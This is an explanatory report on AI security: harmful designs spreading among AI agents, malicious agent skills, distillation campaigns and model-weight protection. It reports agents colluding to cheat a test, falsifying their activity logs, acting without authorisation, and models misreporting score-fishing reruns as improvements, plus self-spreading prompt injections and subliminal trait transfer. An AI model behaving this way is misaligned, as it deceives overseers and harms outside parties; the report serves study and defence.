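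The records were so long that METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or made things up. Some of METR's detailed counts could therefore change, but the broad outline is solid because OpenAI and Hugging Face also found traces of the attack.

### Agents that met on a public website

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller case in the same summer. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, of which 43 used Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

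One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and followed these instructions.

AISI had deliberately given the agents in this case access to the internet, so nobody had broken through a barrier to connect them. Anyone could read the resulting board, including people and agents with no connection to the exercise. The case also makes it harder to attribute the OpenAI incident to one company's training methods. However, AISI warns that it observed only a few events under unusual conditions, and that some of the agents may have thought they were acting in a fictional scenario.

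### How much sharing adds

These incidents don't make clear how much the agents gained by sharing. METR thinks one agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of what the OpenAI agents did, even with a long time to work. For example, some agents agreed to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but give the others useful information, which an agent working alone has no reason to do. Still, by July 13 the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination was a distraction.

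Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which vulnerabilities were real and new. The researchers compared this group with agents that could not communicate and were each assigned a particular part of the code.

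With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents processed 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the coordinating agents and about 310,000 for the independent agents, which makes the coordinating agents look three times as efficient.

But the group had more code to search than the independent agents did. The researchers had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could look anywhere. About half of the group's findings came from outside the core directories.

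In the core directories alone, the group found roughly 133 vulnerabilities. Even if all 27 million tokens are counted toward these, the group used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, compared with 310,000 for the other method. But the other method had only 21 findings, so the difference could be due to chance, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable. Most of the group's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well, but the researchers did not test this.

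The two methods also found mostly different vulnerabilities, with only 12 in common. The group used four times as many tokens as the independent agents but missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities they found. Using both methods would therefore find more flaws than using either alone.

Anthropic still predicts that coordination will become the better approach. The agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. They also kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so they had not yet run out of places to look. If agents become better at specialising, one agent's tool could save dozens of others from building it themselves. One agent can also tell others which type of flaw to look for in their own part of the code. Anderson adds that a real attacker cares about speed as well as token use, since many agents working in parallel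 can do more before the defenders respond.

There are also reasons to doubt the prediction, at least for today's models. Searching for vulnerabilities is easy to divide up, because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together, the older models often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working in separate files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and combined most of it.

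Agents can also fail to use information that other agents have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The information they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had a fact that the others lacked, and together these facts pointed to the right option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. The agents in the groups could share any information, but either they did not mention the decisive facts or the others gave those facts too little weight.

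Sharing a harmful design probably helps agents more when it is a working exploit or a valid password than when it is subtle advice, because an agent can test an exploit or a password and see at once whether it works. The OpenAI agents joined the attack in large numbers just after one of them confirmed that a method worked and posted it for the others.

### Skills in a public registry

Anyone's agent can load a skill from a public registry, whereas a board inside one company reaches only that company's agents. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people often connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. An OpenClaw user can browse thousands of skills there and install one without knowing who wrote it.

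In early 2026, several groups checked how many of these skills were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* reports that the security researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. A typical malicious skill offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos, but came with instructions to install an extra program first. That program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

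In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk report scanning 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, and confirming by hand that 76 were malicious. Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, classified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
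|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of February 16 | about 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

The estimates differ by a factor of six, although the audits covered much of the same registry at about the same time. The audits probably used copies of the registry from different dates and required different amounts of proof to classify a skill as malicious. The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one party that used a program to generate more than 40 similar skills, and attackers often republished the same skill under a new name or from a new account.

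Snyk's automatic scanners also found at least one critical problem, such as hidden instructions or a download from a suspicious source, in 13.4% of the skills in its survey. A flagged skill needs checking, but the flag does not prove that its author meant any harm.

None of these figures measures how many agents the skills reached. Download counts would help, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate them. The same researchers checked the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh, and found almost no critical problems. A typical user of popular skills may therefore face less risk than the totals suggest.

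Some skills give their authors lasting influence over every agent that installs them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a website used by AI agents. The skill runs every few hours without supervision and downloads a new copy of its own instructions each time. Whoever controls the website could change the behaviour of every agent with the skill installed at once. A reviewer who checked the skill on the day of its release could not know what it would contain a month later.

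After the findings in February, ClawHub began scanning skills automatically and blocking those the scanners flagged. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available. Three of them installed software that stole data from Mac computers. Another security company had already exposed one of these in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

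The remaining two were unusual because they made money from the agents' ordinary behaviour. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that earned its author a commission. The other instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the author's digital wallet, as part of a scheme to drive up the price of a new token. The scheme worked better as more agents took part, because outsiders could mistake their activity for real demand.

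ClawHub removed all five malicious skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not estimate how many others the scanners missed, so it is unclear whether the low count means that malicious skills had become rare or only harder to find.

### When a design spreads and when it dies out

A simple model helps to explain why some designs reach hundreds of agents and others go nowhere. Suppose that the contractor's agent in the earlier example turns the company's training recipe into a skill and posts it on a shared board. Some agents read the post, some of the readers adopt the skill, and some of those agents post it again for new readers. R is the average number of new posts that each post leads to:

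R = readers per post × share of readers who adopt × share of adopters who repost

R is the average number of new posts that each post leads to. Epidemiologists use a similar number to describe how a disease spreads. In a hypothetical case where each post has 20 readers, 30% of them adopt the skill and half of the adopters repost it, R is 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3. One post leads to three more, which lead to nine, then 27, then 81.

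If each post has only five readers and nothing else changes, R is 5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each round of posts is smaller than the one before, and the skill dies out after an average of four posts, including the original. By then about six agents have adopted it. That might be acceptable for a mildly harmful skill, but it doesn't much help a company that wanted to keep its recipe secret.

A design eventually stops spreading if R stays below 1. Because R is the product of three factors, a defender can get it below 1 without reducing any of them to zero. For example, if R is 3, halving both the number of readers and the share who adopt the design would lower it to 0.75.

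In the model, every post reaches new readers. But on a message board with a fixed number of agents, growth slows as more of them see the design. With an R of 3, the spread stops accelerating once two-thirds of the agents have seen the design, because each new post then reaches only a third as many new readers as it would have at the start. OpenAI's message board avoided this limit for a while because the company launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them joined.

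R also measures growth per round, and a round can be very short for agents. A person might take days to try a colleague's tool and recommend it to someone else. On OpenAI's board, an agent copied the mailbox idea within minutes of seeing it.

The share of agents that adopt a design can vary widely, even on one board. More than 90% of the active agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only about 7% of the agents in METR's sample used a tool for falsifying parts of their own activity records, although other agents had packaged it and made it available to everyone.

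Some spread does not fit the model. A malicious skill on ClawHub can reach thousands of agents without any of them reposting it, because new visitors keep finding it in the registry. R is then zero, and the size of the audience matters much more. Agents can also invent the same design independently, as they did with the mailboxes and the boards. Removing every copy of a design will not stop it from coming back if agents in the same situation tend to reinvent it.

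### Experiments with self-spreading instructions

Researchers were studying instructions that spread by themselves well before the incidents of 2026. Anderson cites 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari on self-perpetuating prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an agent encounters while working and wrongly follows as an instruction. A self-perpetuating one also makes the agent pass the text on, so nearly every agent that adopts it will repost it. The attack by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which collects the instructions of every agent in an application, also uses a self-perpetuating prompt injection.

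*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines whether ideas can spread in this way too. The researchers gave one agent a strong cause through its system prompt, and the agent then tried to win over others by sending them messages. Some causes were harmless, such as protecting whales. Others were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what the agents' operators would want. One was that AI systems should dominate humans.

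The harmless causes spread among agents running on both models tested. The misaligned ones generally spread less easily, though they did spread among agents running on Google's Gemini. In one trial, agents abandoned their assigned work to pursue AI supremacy and began to probe their computing environment. In some trials, an agent that had picked up an idea from another passed it on to a further group, which is necessary for an idea to spread through a long chain of agents.

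A message's content and the model that reads it both affect how many agents adopt the message. Running all of a company's agents on one model is therefore risky, because a message that persuades one agent will probably persuade many of the others.

Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate at present. Yet more than 90% of the active agents on one board joined an attack. One explanation, Anderson suggests, is that the OpenAI agents mostly found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages gave them a justification and better tools for something they were already doing. An agent that is working normally has much less reason to act on a strange message about AI supremacy.

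He also suspects that realistic spread is hard to reproduce in an experiment, because researchers have to choose which ideas to release and may not choose the ones that would have spread on their own. Researchers probably wouldn't have picked a mistaken theory about how a test is scored, yet this was one of the most influential ideas on OpenAI's board.

People or programs can find and delete messages that state their purpose openly. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible route, in which one agent influences another through subliminal associations, patterns in text that affect a model without expressing the idea in words. Anderson expects this influence to be much harder to filter or monitor, because neither a person nor a program reading the messages would detect anything wrong.

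## What a recipient gains from weights, know-how or outputs

A design can reach hundreds of recipients and do little harm if none of them can use it. In the earlier example, the contractor that writes display software receives the company's training recipe, but it owns no cluster of AI chips, so it cannot train a large model. If the coding agent had sent a password or a working exploit instead, the contractor could have used it the same afternoon.

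### Having a model and knowing how to build one

Whoever holds a model's weights can immediately run the model, train it further and earn money from it without doing any research. But the holder has only that one model, which newer ones will overtake. A training method carries over to later models, and its new owner can adapt it to different chips and data. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some know-how is worth more to a thief than any single model.

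Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers published it in 2017. A company that had stolen the idea before then could have made every language model it trained afterwards easier to use, even though the theft would not have given it a new model to run.

A training method is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, so know-how varies in value from one recipient to another much more than weights do. Someone who lacks these resources can still sell the method to a company that has them, which is probably the worst thing the contractor could do with it.

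The contrast is less sharp in practice. Using weights also takes computing power, though far less than training a model. An operator would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the files for Kimi K3. Weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a thief who takes a model gains a little know-how.

Some know-how, however, takes few resources to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning (a short round of extra training), better prompts and better software around the model. With these, a small team or even one person can make a freely downloadable model more capable. A leaked agent specification is also useful to a recipient with few resources, who needs only access to a suitable model.

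RAND's comparison rests on argument rather than measurement, and the report deliberately does not estimate the damage from any particular theft. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek reported using about a tenth of the computing power and money. Good methods evidently made up for some of the missing hardware. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek therefore had the chips and engineers needed to use know-how, which most recipients lack.

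### How many months a method is worth

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a method's value can be roughly measured by the computing power it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

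At that rate, t months of progress reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(t/8). A method that reduces it by a factor of k is therefore worth

t = 8 × log2(k) months

of average progress. If the company's recipe lets it train a model with a quarter of the usual computing power, k is 4 and the recipe is worth 16 months. A competitor that obtained it could train the kind of model that it would otherwise have had to wait 16 months to afford.

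The eight-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of about five to 14 months, and the result varies greatly across that range.

| Reduction in computing power (k) | Worth if halving takes 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

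The calculation also assumes that the trend continued after 2023, that the recipient doesn't already have an equivalent method, and that the new method works well with the recipient's existing ones. The last assumption often fails because two methods may fix the same inefficiency.

The proportion of computing power that a method saves may depend on how much the recipient uses. Earlier work implied that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, added estimates for the rest from other research, and could explain an improvement of less than 100-fold. Much of the gap came from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power. So a recipe that saves a large company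 three-quarters of its computing power might save much less for a small laboratory, which also has fewer chips to begin with.

Sixteen months is also too long an estimate when companies keep buying more chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have added roughly another threefold. Together these increase a leading developer's effective computing power about 15-fold each year. At that pace, a fourfold gain is worth only about six months of progress. If other developers would discover the same method within three months anyway, the thief's advantage over them lasts only three months.

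The same trend gradually removes the main obstacle for a recipient with little money. If the eight-month halving continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $550,000 in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. This would help someone who wants one particular dangerous ability and does not need to keep up with the field, but not a company that wants to compete with the best models of that time.

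### Being told a method and having to invent it

AI agents can also receive know-how, and in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test that bears on how much they gain from it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often learns only whether its answer was right. SDPO uses fuller feedback. If a model writes a program that crashes, SDPO gives the same model the error message and has it recalculate how likely each piece of its original program should have been. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities. The model acts as its own teacher and does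 not have to write new answers to do so.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of AI chip time each. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could reach the internet. Epoch later tested two newer models that had probably been trained on the paper, and reran Fable 5 with the paper's text supplied.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
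|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the full paper | Below the original result |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably memorised details | Highest score, but below the original result |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had probably memorised details | Tried SDPO, abandoned it; below the original result |

Sol's improvement was 15% when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous assessment put it at 35%, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Even the smaller improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned.

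Astra built its method on a partial copy of SDPO, and Owen and Bye think its memory of SDPO accounts for most of its score. But Astra is also newer and more capable than Sol, so it might have beaten Sol without ever having seen the paper. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a fairer measure of the value of being told the answer, because only the information changes, though it involves a single model and a single technique.

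More surprisingly, no model matched SDPO even with the answer available. Fable 5.1 started to implement the right method but gave up after several bad results. This supports RAND's view that know-how needs skilled people, or at least skilled agents, to put it into practice. A published paper also leaves out a lot that its authors know, such as which settings to try when the first attempt fails. A thief who copied the researchers' code and notes would be better off than someone who had only read the paper.

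Agents may also have trouble recognising good know-how when they receive it. Both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then presented the score as an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's report did not mention its own. Checking whether a training technique works may cost thousands of dollars, unlike checking a leaked password, so a message board where agents share such techniques could fill up with useless ones.

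These results will probably date quickly. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on the test.

### How distillation works

A company can obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights or training recipe. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

The developer first collects prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, for example by running the teacher's programs to see if they work. Next, it trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts. The student can usually write fluently already, so it does not have to learn language from the beginning. Finally, the developer tests the student for weak areas and collects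 more prompts for those.

How much the student learns from each answer depends on what the developer can see. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. If the developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them. Write p_T(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some position in the text, and p_S(v) for the student's. Training then tries to minimise

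L = Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where the sum runs over every possible token v, and the developer adds up L over all positions in the text. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Most commercial services return only text, perhaps with the probabilities of a few tokens. The developer then knows which token y the teacher chose at each position, and minimises

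L = −log p_S(y)

again added up over all positions. The student simply learns to make the teacher's actual words more likely.

Suppose a sentence begins "The bridge is", and the teacher gives a 70% probability to "safe", 20% to "closed" and 10% to "old". With the first formula, the student learns all three numbers from one example, while with the second it sees only the word "safe" and learns nothing about how the teacher ranks the alternatives. If the developer sent the same prompt hundreds of times, the three words would appear in roughly those proportions, so text alone can teach the student the same thing, but it takes hundreds of samples instead of one example. Someone who has stolen a model's weights can read all the probabilities directly, which makes the stolen model an ideal teacher as well as a product.

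### What passes to the student

Training on text alone can still be very effective. For its report on R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning generated by its own R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics examination. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that it had to develop its reasoning through trial and error, and this version solved 47%. Because both versions started from the same model, the result shows fairly clearly that a model can gain more from a stronger model's outputs than from its own practice.

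Earlier research was less encouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged these models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident style and had hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training examples.

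The two findings are compatible. The later student started as a stronger model and learned from long worked solutions instead of short replies. Its examples focused on the skill that DeepSeek tested. Distillation seems to work best when the student already has most of the necessary knowledge and the outputs show it how to use it.

The student does not receive much of what makes the teacher valuable, including its training recipe, its private data and the tools its operator connected to it. It learns little about subjects that the prompts did not cover, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The student's developer can use it straight away, as it could with stolen weights, but cannot work out from the outputs how to build a better teacher. To keep up, the developer has to collect new outputs each time the teacher improves.

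### The accusations against Chinese companies

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models in their research. The dispute is about companies that distil other companies' models on a large scale against the owners' wishes.

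In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. The accounts would have been hard to spot individually, because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in a memo against foreign entities, mainly in China. He wrote that such campaigns let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

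The US government went further in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

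According to the advisory, the firms spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. They sent some requests through cloud companies and others through resellers that hide the customer's identity. They used a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China, and they bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The firms also checked the quality of the answers in case the provider had started deliberately making them worse.

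The Chinese embassy had already dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The accusers have their own interests, since the American companies compete with the six firms and the US government wants to stay ahead of China. But the advisory names specific companies and methods, and it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had separately reported about three of the firms.

It is harder to tell how much the firms gained. NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy and say that it made training a leading model much faster and cheaper. The amount of text seems small for such a large effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of stolen outputs would be less than a thousandth as much. The firms must have needed their own data, chips and engineers to build the models that they then improved. But the 800,000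 examples in DeepSeek's own experiment were also a tiny amount next to Qwen's earlier training data, and they raised Qwen's score by more than 25 percentage points over direct training. Distillation probably saved the firms a lot of work on particular skills, such as reasoning and programming, but could not have replaced the rest of their research.

### Reasoning traces

The most useful outputs for a student are often reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, while the trace shows each step, including mistakes and how the model corrected them. Developers therefore often hide the full trace and show users only a summary. The September advisory lists extracting this hidden reasoning among the firms' more advanced tactics.

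In October 2026 researchers at Xint, whose AI tool had found the Copy Fail flaw, reported a weakness in OpenAI's compaction process (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). Compaction shortens the record of a long session so that a model can carry on working. The weakness let the researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival. Xint showed that this was possible, but not that any company had done it.

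The finding matters especially for agents because they work in long sessions and often hand over part of the record to another agent. If that part contains hidden reasoning, an agent can pass on valuable training material while appearing only to continue a task.

### Safeguards and unwanted habits

Anthropic argues that models made by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. This is plausible because a developer that wants a capable student model asks questions the teacher will answer, and has reason to delete any refusals from the training data. The student is then trained on thousands of examples of skilled help and hardly any refusals.

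Other traits can pass to a student even when the developer tries to remove them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd behaviours in versions of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the current date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both behaviours largely to the teacher model that had written the answers in the training examples. Deleting the examples that showed a behaviour often worked surprisingly badly. For some small groups of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not.

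One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that was not purely numerical and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

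The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait, misalignment. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code, and again had it produce only numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

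The trait generally passed on only when teacher and student started from the same base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are different models but did pass traits to each other, apparently because both began training from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that both models begin with the same weights, and that a small change Δ_T turns one of them into the teacher. For small changes, the effect on the model's outputs for any given set of prompts is about J × Δ_T, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step of size η to imitate those outputs, using the squared error as its measure, its own weights change by

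Δ_S = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ_T

To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η × |J × Δ_T|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher and normally moves partly towards it, whatever the prompts were about. The step changes the weights, so it can affect answers on unrelated subjects. A student with a different starting point has a different table J, so the two parts no longer combine into a square and the result is no longer guaranteed.

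This makes subliminal learning an unlikely problem for a rival company that builds its own base model and distils somebody else's. It is a bigger concern inside one organisation, where many agents may share a base model and developers may train new versions on the outputs of old ones. An agent with a hidden fault could then pass it on through files that look harmless. The effect also depends on training, since a model did not pick up the trait when Cloud and colleagues only showed it the numbers in a prompt. Weckbecker and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, studied a separate effect that works on agents as they read.

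### Harmful software and harmful physical designs

Harmful designs are easiest to use when they are software. The recipient can run a copied exploit without understanding why it works, and an agent can do the same in seconds. The exploit still needs a suitable target. The Copy Fail script, for example, works only for someone who already has an account on the machine. But the recipient does not have to make anything, and if an attempt fails, an agent can read the error message and try again with almost no effort.

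Using a physical or biological design also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Laboratory work depends on many small judgements that people learn by doing it, and written instructions seldom capture them all. A mistake may take days to show up, and its cause may be unclear.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured how much AI helps with this kind of work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use language models. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble stages of work with viruses.

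Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI, compared with 55.3% without it. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

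AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biosecurity problems. Participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI help on three of four sets of problems. The two trials suggest that AI can supply much of the knowledge a novice lacks without supplying the practical skill.

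Neither trial tested what happens when someone hands over a complete design, but the group without AI in the laboratory trial gives some indication. These participants could look up as much published scientific advice as they liked, and nearly all of them still failed to finish. A document from another agent would probably not have helped most of them much more, particularly since they could not have asked it questions when an experiment went wrong.

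This evidence is a weaker guide to the present than it looks. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. It also tested only novices. A trained biologist already has the skills they lacked and might need only the missing written information.

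## How model weights are protected

Someone who steals a leading model's weights avoids almost all the cost of making them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in early 2023, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked.

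Model weights are easier to guard than most other designs because the files are huge and few of the people who use a model need to read them. RAND focused on weights partly for this reason, and its scale is still the usual way to describe how well a company protects them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing staff, getting a spy hired or breaking into a building with weapons. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real targets, and some are cheap. A USB cable that gives full remote control of a device costs $180. The list also includes distillation, which needs no access to the weights.

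The attackers fall into five classes based on the capacity of the operation, not the person or country behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these definitions in their work on know-how.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
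| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The budgets understate what a state can do, because they cover only the operation itself. An intelligence agency may already have the tools, the access to telephone networks and the knowledge of undisclosed software flaws that an operation requires. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

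Insiders are in OC3 even though a single employee has far less money and expertise than a criminal group. The employee makes up for this with access, and RAND judged that stopping either takes about the same investment.

The experts also rated how feasible each attack would be for each class against an average technology company with basic security. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore defend itself well against criminals without addressing these eight. The ratings for states are the least certain, because the experts disagreed more about them and most state operations never become public.

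### What each level adds

Each weight security level, or WSL, describes the protection needed to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND lists measures for each level, and every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| WSL1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| WSL2 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
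| WSL3 | Central storage, restricted interfaces, approval by more than one person, a programme against insider threats |
| WSL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, tests of employees' integrity |
| WSL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, very few trusted suppliers |

WSL1 and WSL2 consist mostly of good practice that any careful technology company might follow. WSL3 is a bigger change because the company must assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as a member of staff. At WSL4, the company can no longer rely on software alone at the most critical points, and may have to change how it builds data centres. RAND considered WSL5 impossible to achieve when the report came out in 2024.

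The upper levels also require independent layers of security, with two at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. If an attacker has a probability p of getting through each layer, the probability of getting through all n layers is pⁿ. An attacker who gets through a single layer 30% of the time would get through two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time, and eight layers about once in 15,000 attempts.

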